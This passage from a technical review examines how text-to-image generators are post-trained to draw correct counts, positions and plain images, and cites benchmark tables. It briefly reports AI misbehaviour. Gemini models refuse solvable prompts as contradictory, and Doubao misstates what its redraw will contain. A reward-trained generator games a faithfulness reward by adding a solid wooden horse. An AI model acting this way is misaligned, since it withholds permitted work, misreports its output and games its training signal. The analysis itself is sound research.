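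In *ESPLoRA*, Rigo, Stornaiuolo and colleagues (2025) selected their training pictures more strictly. They took spatial relations from photographs of city scenes, turned them into prompts, and generated pictures from the prompts with FLUX.1. They kept a picture only if object detection and geometric rules confirmed every relation in the prompt. They then used LoRA to fine-tune FLUX.1 and SDXL on these pictures. This worked better than training on the original photographs.

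The gains were small. Averaged over six relations, accuracy rose from about 22% to 26% for SDXL and from 33% to 36% for FLUX.1. Scores on non-spatial prompts did not change, though counting could have worsened without changing the overall score.

FLUX.1 was better at placing one object above another (41%) than below it (33%), and the gap remained after training. "A lamp above a table" and "a table below a lamp" describe the same arrangement, so the difference probably comes from how the model processes the words. Rigo and colleagues therefore rewrite prompts into the form that the model handles better.

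These methods depend on the generator, or a stronger one, already producing correct pictures. In Flow-GRPO's comparison, fine-tuning on the generator's own best images also improved accuracy, but less than GRPO did.

### Pictures with known counts

Code can make training pictures with correct counts that a generator rarely produces. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* pasted 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing at random positions on a grey background. It fine-tuned three generators on these pictures with LoRA, then asked them for 1 to 50 rabbits, which were not in the training data. The table shows the average error in the number of rabbits.

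| Training pictures | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 50,000 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 500,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

A generator that always drew 25 rabbits would be off by 12.5 on average. The base models did worse than that and the trained models did much better, so fine-tuning taught them at least a rough link between the number requested and the number drawn. Yue and Vance found no improvement in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but they trained it on its own pictures and tested only larger numbers.

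Most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 pictures, and exact accuracy stayed below 23%. After training on 5,000 pictures, FLUX.1-dev drew the right number in 78% of pictures for requests below ten, but in only 4% for requests of 30 or more. Its average error on those large requests was 7.6, whereas always drawing 40 objects would have given an error of about 5, so there is little sign that the model distinguished requests for 35 from requests for 45.

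The researchers conclude that the limitation is inherent in diffusion models. This experiment isn't enough to show this, because LoRA restricts how the network can change. Training all the weights might work better.

In their own solution, a program places a box for each object in the starting noise and reduces the noise inside it to a tenth of its strength. Trained with this method, FLUX.1-dev got 85% of the counts right, up from 20%. But the program sets the number of boxes, so it does much of the counting for the generator.

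Ordinary fine-tuning helped less on natural scenes with two to six objects, raising FLUX.1-dev's accuracy only from 72.5% to 74.8%. Accuracy rose from 44% to 61% on requests for six objects but fell from 88% to 81% on requests for three.

### Pairs that differ in one requirement

A correct picture of four cups also has a particular style, background and lighting, and fine-tuning on it teaches the generator all of these along with the number. Training on two similar pictures with different numbers of cups makes the meaning of the number clearer.

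Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, built a dataset of such pairs called BiComp and a training method called BiDPO. They made the pairs automatically:

1. FLUX.1-dev drew two to four pictures for each of about 50,000 captions.
2. Other models wrote new captions to match what the pictures actually showed. For counts, they used the number of objects found by a detector.
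3. A vision-language model changed a detail in each caption, such as the number of cups, and an image editor made the same change to the picture.
4. A vision-language model checked the pictures against their captions, and the program discarded those that failed.

Moving objects with an image editor proved difficult, so for positions a language model wrote two layouts and another generator drew a picture from each. The two pictures in a pair may differ in more than position. The full dataset has 57,474 original pictures and 94,502 edited ones, including about 11,000 edited for number and 7,900 for position.

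BiDPO adapts the Diffusion-DPO loss. Let s(x, c) be the trained network's denoising error on picture x with caption c, minus the base model's error. If picture A shows three cups and picture B shows four, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(−β · [s(A, "three cups") − s(A, "four cups")]) − log σ(−β · [s(B, "four cups") − s(B, "three cups")])

Each half compares two captions for the same picture. If picture A has nicer lighting, that affects both of its terms about equally and cancels out, so making pictures more attractive doesn't lower the loss. Each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so the generator can't lower the total loss simply by getting worse at one of the captions.

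BiDPO also gives more weight to the part of the picture that changed. Errors outside the boxes around edited objects count half as much as errors inside them. The researchers did not use this weighting for numbers and positions, because these depend on the whole picture.

They fine-tuned SDXL on about 42,000 samples from BiComp and 12,000 from an existing dataset, VisMin, and compared several versions of the training. The first three columns show the percentage of correct images on GenEval, and the last shows T2I-CompBench's score for numbers.

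| Training | All categories | Counting | Position | Numbers, T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 42 | 11 | 50.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52 | 37 | 9 | 50.1 |
| DPO with two pictures | 53 | 15 | 14 | 39.3 |
| DPO with two captions for one picture | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6.1 |
| BiDPO without region weights | 61 | 52 | 16 | 59.8 |
| BiDPO with region weights | 62 | 56 | 17 | 59.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not help, so the improvement must come from the comparisons. But comparing two pictures for one caption, as ordinary DPO does, made counting much worse. The paper gives no explanation. Perhaps the network learned to avoid traces left by the image editor, since the edited pictures were the rejected examples.

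Training with two captions but only one picture ruined the generator. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visual guidance. Another likely reason is that the edited captions never matched the picture, so the network could lower the loss by getting worse at denoising the picture when given those captions. In BiDPO, each edited caption also has a picture that it correctly describes.

The counting gain is large, and slightly higher in the paper's main results, at 59%. Position improved much less. Even in the main results, SDXL got 81% of GenEval's arrangements wrong, and its T2I-CompBench score for spatial relations rose only from 21.2 to 23.4. On the harder GenEval 2, the strict score rose from 9.1 to 10.9.

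As well as becoming more accurate, the pictures became more attractive according to HPS v2, whose average score rose from 30.2 to 32.9. The loss doesn't reward attractiveness directly, but SDXL may have picked up some of the style of the FLUX.1-dev pictures in the training data.

### Why narrow training can damage other skills

Li and colleagues also tested the generator on GenEval after the flat-colour training. Its scores fell in every category, including counting and position. The paper shows the decline in a graph but doesn't state its size.

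CoMPaSS, which fine-tunes generators on pictures with clearly stated spatial relations, had a similar result. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) reports that it made Stable Diffusion 2.1 better at positioning objects, but lowered colour accuracy from 85% to 71% and counting accuracy from 44% to 20%.

This probably happens because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If all the training pictures are flat, a change that makes every picture flatter lowers the loss, even if it would spoil a picture of four giraffes. Nothing in the training data would correct this. Mixing in ordinary captioned pictures or adding a KL penalty might help.

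Reinforcement learning on coloured shapes, by contrast, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score by about 11 points. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Flat colours | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| Training pictures | drawn by code | made by the generator |
| Training prompts | about 2,400, each used about 40 times | 96,000, each used once |
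| What the prompts specify | colour | colour, shape, number, position and more |
| Pictures per update | 32 | 768 |
| KL penalty | none reported | β = 0.04 |
| LoRA's r | 16 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Updates | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The learning rate and number of updates are the same, so neither is an obvious explanation, although the same learning rate can have different effects with a different loss. The KL penalty probably helped protect the generator's other skills. Training the generator on its own pictures may also have helped, because each update only makes some of them more likely than others and doesn't push it toward an entirely new kind of picture.

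The shape prompts also give practice in counting and positioning, which GenEval tests, so gains in these skills could hide some of the damage from the shape training. Training on flat colours gives no such practice. Qwen-Image's GenEval score also had further to fall, because it started much higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's.

Fine-tuning on correct examples doesn't always cause this much damage. Fine-tuning SDXL on BiComp's varied pictures lowered its GenEval score by only one point. This suggests that the damage may come more from narrow data than from supervised fine-tuning itself, although this run also lasted only 200 steps and used a smaller correction, with r set to 8.

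A better test would use the same generator and the same shape prompts for both methods. The program behind VVRBench draws a correct picture for every task, so researchers could use those pictures for supervised fine-tuning, with and without a KL penalty. Li and colleagues, who created VVRBench, suggest fine-tuning on their data before reinforcement learning but have not yet tried it.

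## Released generators and the training their makers report

Most of the controlled experiments used open generators from 2025 or earlier, which are weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The scores of newer systems show which simple instructions they still get wrong, and their technical reports describe what the developers used post-training for.

### Scores on coloured shapes

Li and colleagues built VVRBench and ran all 10,000 of its tasks on two OpenAI generators and ten generators with downloadable weights. The table lists eight of these generators and the percentage of tasks each one solved.

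| Generator | All tasks | Complexity 3–16 | 16–21 | 21–26 | 26–31 | 31–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 86.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-Image-1-mini | 26.4 | 74.1 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 19.2 | 49.9 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 18.8 | 45.5 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5.8 | 19.2 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.9 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
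| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.8 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

GPT-Image-2 solves nearly all the easier tasks and two thirds of the hardest. The best open generators fail about half the tasks in the easiest range. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 46.6% after reinforcement learning on matched shape tasks, more than twice FLUX.2-dev's score. The low scores of open generators may therefore be due more to a lack of training on such tasks than to a fixed limit.

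The researchers tested newer commercial systems on a subset of 820 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, released in September 2026, solved 84.5%, and GPT-Image-2 solved 82.2%. Four of Google's Gemini image models solved between 37% and 47%. Gemini-3-Pro-Image solved fewer of the easiest tasks than GPT-Image-1-mini (62% against 93%) but more of the hardest (13% against 3%).

Generators seem to fail some easy tasks by adding unwanted decoration. Given a prompt for an orange circle on a plain pale pink background with no other coloured objects, a commercial model added vases, a bowl and an apple. A prompt for a yellow square produced a lemon and a mug as well as the square. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that generators tend to produce full scenes rather than bare ones.

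A harder set called VVRBench-Challenge has 720 tasks with complexity from 45 to 80. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst scores highest at 21.4%, followed by GPT-Image-2 at 10.3% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Image at 7.4%. Sunburst's score falls from 31.7% on the easiest third of the set to 7.9% on the hardest third.

### Which requirements fail

The researchers also recorded which requirements failed in the Challenge pictures. The table gives the percentage of checks passed for a selection of requirements.

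| Requirement | Average of seven commercial models | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst |
|---|---|---|
| The requested colour appears | 97 | 99 |
| The background has the right colour | 96 | 100 |
| The objects have the right shape | 94 | 99 |
| One whole group is left of another | 76 | 88 |
| A group has the exact number | 65 | 81 |
| All objects in a set are the same size | 47 | 74 |
| The picture has no unrequested objects | 46 | 62 |
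| Each object contains a different object | 34 | 27 |
| One group is a stated multiple of another | 33 | 58 |
| Two groups have the same number | 31 | 56 |

The models rarely get a colour or shape wrong. They mostly fail requirements that concern a whole set of objects, especially those that relate one count to another.

An image generator that usually gets a single count right will still often fail when a prompt contains many counts. The average Challenge task has just over five groups of objects. If Sunburst passed each count check 81% of the time and the checks were independent, it would pass all of them in only about a third of its pictures.

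The OpenAI models also score very differently on two similar requirements. Sunburst passes 92% of checks that each object is inside a different object, but only 27% of checks that each object contains a different one. For GPT-Image-2, the figures are 83% and 19%. When the two groups of objects are the same size, both requirements describe the same arrangement. The comparison is rough because the checks come from different tasks, but the gap resembles FLUX.1's greater difficulty with "below" than with "above", and it suggests that wording still matters for the strongest systems.

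Models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses. On the main benchmark, HunyuanImage-2.1 scored 10.7 points lower on tasks that compare sizes than on other tasks of the same complexity. FLUX.2-dev scored 4.0 points lower on tasks that compare quantities, but no lower on tasks about positions.

Gemini models sometimes returned text instead of an image, usually with the claim that the request was contradictory or too complex. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did this most often, returning no image for 39 of the 720 Challenge prompts. In one case, its text said that nine red squares could not all be in one column unless they were also all in the same row, although any vertical stack has them in one column and different rows. Every task has a solution, so these refusals are errors in reasoning about the prompt, before drawing starts.

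### Flat colours and exact shapes

Violin measures how far a picture differs from the exact image requested, so lower scores are better. Li and colleagues built it and tested seven generators on flat colours and on single shapes of a stated size and position. Each average in the table covers five errors, some of which appear in the other columns.

| Generator | Flat colour, average | Distance from the colour | Variation within the picture | Shapes, average | Error in size | Error in position |
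|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0.091 | 0.206 | 0.064 | 0.407 | 0.703 | 0.267 |
| Z-Image | 0.061 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.376 | 0.686 | 0.409 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.057 | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.337 | 0.630 | 0.128 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.304 | 0.659 | 0.122 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.053 | 0.126 | 0.033 | 0.282 | 0.597 | 0.097 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.051 | 0.137 | 0.006 | 0.134 | 0.278 | 0.033 |
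| Seedream 5.0 | 0.049 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.207 | 0.376 | 0.070 |

The flat-colour averages are close together, even though colour varies about eight times as much within Qwen-Image's pictures as within GPT-Image-2's. This is because GPT-Image-2 is no closer than Qwen-Image to the target colour. Part of that distance probably comes from Violin's colour chart, whose "red" differs from what most people would call pure red.

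The generators differ much more clearly on shapes. All of them except FLUX.1 can draw the requested shape, with form errors of at most 0.046. They have more trouble with its size and position. On average, GPT-Image-2 misses the requested centre by about 3% of the picture's diagonal, and Z-Image by about 41%. Even GPT-Image-2 has an average size error of 0.278.

In a third task, the generator receives a photograph and must cover an exact region of it. GPT-Image-2 is again best, with an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.280 for Seedream 5.0 and 0.366 for Nano Banana 2.

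### Thirteen eggs

Counting errors also became a popular complaint in China in November 2026. Users posted that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, kept drawing the wrong number of eggs when they asked for 13, even after replying that it had made a mistake. A reporter tried the same request for 上游新闻's *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？* ("Has generating 13 eggs stumped the AIs?", 2026), and Doubao drew 12. When the reporter asked for 14, Doubao replied that it would add one to the previous picture, but drew 13. It also failed to draw 14 roses or 14 basketballs, and Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qianwen drew wrong numbers too.

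This was an informal test with a few prompts, and the article doesn't identify the image models behind the chatbots. Still, it shows that ordinary users of widely used products had this problem in late 2026. Tests with T2ICountBench in early 2025 had already found that accuracy fell as the requested number rose.

When the reporter asked Doubao why, it answered that image generators prioritize a natural, good-looking picture and treat the number as a loose description. This is the aesthetic explanation again, but a chatbot's answer about its own workings is poor evidence, since it may only repeat what people have written on the subject. The support service suggested asking for "a dozen eggs" as a workaround.

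Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, pointed the reporter to a related weakness in vision models. In one experiment, an open Qwen vision model counted 10 to 20 objects correctly 10.0% of the time when given the plain picture and 50.4% of the time when lines divided the picture into four parts. A vision model that counts this badly would be a poor source of reward for training a generator to draw 13 eggs, and it couldn't reliably detect mistakes in the finished pictures.

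### What developers use post-training for

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes fine-tuning on carefully annotated images to correct specific shortcomings and make pictures more realistic and detailed. Most of the preference training uses DPO because it runs efficiently at scale. The generator makes several images for each prompt, and annotators pick the best and the worst, or report that none is good enough. When a prompt comes with a reference image, annotators compare the generated images with it and reject the worst one if it differs greatly. GRPO then makes finer adjustments on a smaller scale.

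The description of direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't include a separate check for counts or positions, so training penalizes a picture with the wrong number of cups only if the mistake affects which picture the annotators prefer.

For lettering, the developers also used code to make correct examples for pretraining. One program places paragraphs of text on clean backgrounds and discards the whole paragraph if any character fails to display properly. Another fills in templates for slides and app screens to teach the generator exact layouts. This approach isn't specific to letters, so a similar program could draw 13 eggs in many arrangements. However, the fine-tuning experiments suggest that the generator would also need varied data to keep its other skills.

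The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* states that supervised fine-tuning substantially improved both faithfulness to prompts and aesthetic quality, so the two can improve together. But "faithfulness" covers everything in a prompt, so this result doesn't show that the model got better at producing the requested number of objects. Ovis-Image's DPO stage uses preferences from both people and models.

Microsoft's report *Lens* (2026) describes a generator with 3.8 billion weights. According to the developers, the base model already followed prompts strictly, so they used reinforcement learning mainly to remove visual errors and improve composition. GPT-4.1 wrote 8,406 training prompts and, for each prompt, ten criteria for judging the pictures. The developers added an eleventh criterion, that the whole image should be coherent and physically plausible. GPT-4.1-mini scored the pictures against these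 criteria during 180 steps of training, and the scores served as the reward.

The training may have improved counting. Each prompt includes one to four of five kinds of detail, among them counts and spatial relations. If prompts were equally likely to have one, two, three or four details, about half specified a count and about half specified a position, and the criteria would normally cover these details. The trained model scores 93% on GenEval overall, with 91% on counting and 92% on position. A version trained on a quarter of the prompts scored 91.6% overall, so most of the result doesn't depend on the full set.

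OpenAI describes its newest generators mainly by what they can do. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, summarises OpenAI's announcement that the models follow instructions better over several turns, respond faster, and keep the subjects of reference photos more recognisable. These claims do not include a training method. Outside researchers can only send prompts to the OpenAI and Google models and examine the images they get back, so the scores they give reflect the whole system, including any steps before or after image generation.

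### Combining preference and rubric rewards

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) examines post-training on strong generators much more closely. The researchers further trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, neither of which they had made, and could compare each generator directly with its further-trained version. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena Intelligence, which runs a website where people vote on pictures from competing generators.

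They combined three rewards:

- **Preference.** A reward model trained on about 5 million votes from the website predicts which picture people will like. The researchers repeated the experiments with PickScore in its place.
- **Faithfulness.** A language model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, about what the picture should show. The reward is the share of questions that a vision-language model answers with "yes". If an object is missing, all questions about its colour, number or position count as failed too.
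- **Constraints.** Further questions ask whether the picture is free of things the user didn't want, including prominent objects or decoration that the prompt didn't request.

The constraint reward applies only to prompts that must be followed strictly, such as a spaceship "with no background", and not to prompts like "cat in red moccasins", where the user leaves the setting open. A language model decides which prompts are strict, and its decisions matched people's 89.5% of the time.

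Each reward has its own scale, so the researchers subtract the batch average and divide by the standard deviation before adding them:

R = z_preference + z_faithfulness + g · z_constraint

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. They then train with DiffusionNFT, which converts each image's total into a weight w between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. If v is the direction that leads to the image and v_old is the old network's prediction, the loss for a single image is lowest when the new prediction is

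v_old + (2w − 1) · (v − v_old)

An average image leaves the prediction unchanged. A better one pulls the prediction towards itself, and a worse one pushes it away.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each compared pictures from the trained and original versions of FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders. The table shows how often the trained version won, so 50% means no overall change.

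| Rewards | Arena reward, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| All three, constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| All three, constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Average of two trained models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

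Training on preference alone brought no reliable improvement. The pictures became more generically embellished and left out requested content. They lost to the original model's pictures more often than not when judged only on faithfulness to the prompt, and the losses grew as training continued. With the Arena reward, the pictures stayed at least as attractive as before. The loss of accuracy seen with HPS v2 on FLUX.1-dev therefore isn't limited to old reward models or weak generators.

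Faithfulness alone did even worse, with a win rate of 37% from either judge. The pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Combining faithfulness with preference brought back the requested objects but sometimes added extra ones. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. This happens because a solid horse makes it easier to answer "yes" when asked whether the toys are there, and no question in the reward penalises an extra object.

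The constraint reward removes some of these additions. When the researchers applied it to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field, so they limited it to strict prompts. The size of its benefit is uncertain. In Gemini's scores, adding it to preference and faithfulness gained 5.3 points with the Arena reward and 0.4 with PickScore. In GPT-5.4's scores, the gains were 0.4 and 7.4. The paper's text reports Gemini gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points, which don't match its table. On 791 prompts from another source, the gain was only 0.7 points.

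The researchers then examined 205 of the trained model's failures and found two recurring faults: meaningless lettering and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for a drawing. They added detectors for both. If a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference reward but leaves the other rewards unchanged. A picture with scores of 1.2 for preference, 0.3 for faithfulness and −0.5 for constraints would normally total 1.0, but with garbled lettering it would total −0.2. Giving a separate reward for passing the detectors instead produced a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5%, perhaps because the model could earn reward just by satisfying the detectors.

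Training with the detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but it changed which prompts the model failed on. One version clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. Averaging the two versions' weight changes gave the best model in the table.

People's votes on the Arena website confirm the overall gain. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose by 69 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4's rose by about 20 points, which corresponds to about 53%. Preference training can also do a lot of harm to a generator that is already good. When Ideogram 4 was trained on the Arena preference reward, it won only 27% of Gemini's comparisons, even with an added reward for lettering. Adding the faithfulness and constraint rewards raised this to 55%.

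None of these figures measures counts or positions separately, and the design gives both limited weight. In a prompt with 18 questions, a wrong object count lowers the faithfulness score by one eighteenth. If faithfulness scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the penalty would be about 0.37 after scaling, and a slightly more attractive picture could offset it. A short prompt with three questions would penalise the same mistake six times as much, but the researchers set their filter to reject very short or generic training prompts, so few requests like "a plain red image" are likely to have survived.

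### Why released scores can't isolate post-training

Ban and colleagues compared each generator with its own earlier version, a control that is missing when different companies' products are compared. *Lens* collects GenEval scores for many of these products, shown here as percentages.

| Generator | Weights (billions) | All categories | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 3.8 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
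| LongCat-Image | 6 | 87 | 86 | 75 |
| Z-Image | 6 | 84 | 78 | 62 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 | 87 | 89 | 76 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 80 | 72 | 48 | 42 |
| GPT Image 1 | – | 84 | 85 | 75 |
| Seedream 3.0 | – | 84 | 91 | 47 |
| Seedream 4.0 | – | 84 | 72 | 76 |

The largest generator has the lowest scores and the smallest has the highest, so size doesn't determine the scores. Seedream's overall score stayed at 84% from one version to the next, while its counting score fell by 19 points and its position score rose by 29. Post-training, new data or a new design could have caused either change.

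GenEval scores are also a poor guide to how well a model follows other simple instructions. Qwen-Image scores 87% on GenEval, but its later version solves only 5.8% of VVRBench. After training on GenEval's own templates, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 95%, higher than every product in the table. A high score may therefore reflect training on similar prompts.

Some generators' pretraining data were filtered in ways that could remove plain images. The Lens team discarded pictures with low entropy, a measure of how varied the brightness values are. A flat red image has only one brightness value, so its entropy is zero and this filter would remove it. A second filter, for blurred pictures, would also remove it, because that filter checks for sharp changes in brightness and a flat image has none. The Qwen-Image team filtered out overexposed pictures and reported that images with very high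 brightness scores typically contain large white areas. A generator pretrained on few plain images may fail to draw one, whatever its post-training rewarded.

Training captions also differ. For Lens, GPT-4.1 wrote captions of about 109 words that included the positions of objects, and it did this for all 800 million training images. In a small-scale test using the same images and network, the developers got better GenEval scores with such captions than with short ones. They also got better scores by replacing only the text encoder with a stronger one. Detailed captions or a stronger text encoder could therefore raise accuracy before post-training begins.

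Many systems also rewrite the prompt before passing it to the generator. *Lens* describes this as standard practice, and its system uses GPT-5.5 by default to expand a short request into a detailed description. This can help with simple instructions, because "four cups" can become a list of four cups with a place for each. Kamath and colleagues found very high acceptance rates for expanded GenEval prompts, which is consistent with this.

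Rewriting prompts can also do harm. Under the official instructions for FLUX.2's rewriter, a language model must preserve the user's intent but add details such as textures, materials, lighting and shadows. For a plain red image, any of these additions would be a mistake. Ban and colleagues used this rewriter for both versions of FLUX.2-dev in their main comparison, so the comparison is fair but doesn't show how either version handles the user's original words.

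A developer can improve the rewriter without training anything. The Lens team gave GPT-5.5 written summaries of failed pictures, asked it to revise the rewriter's instructions, and repeated the process. A system updated this way can score higher on counts or positions even though the weights of its image network are unchanged.
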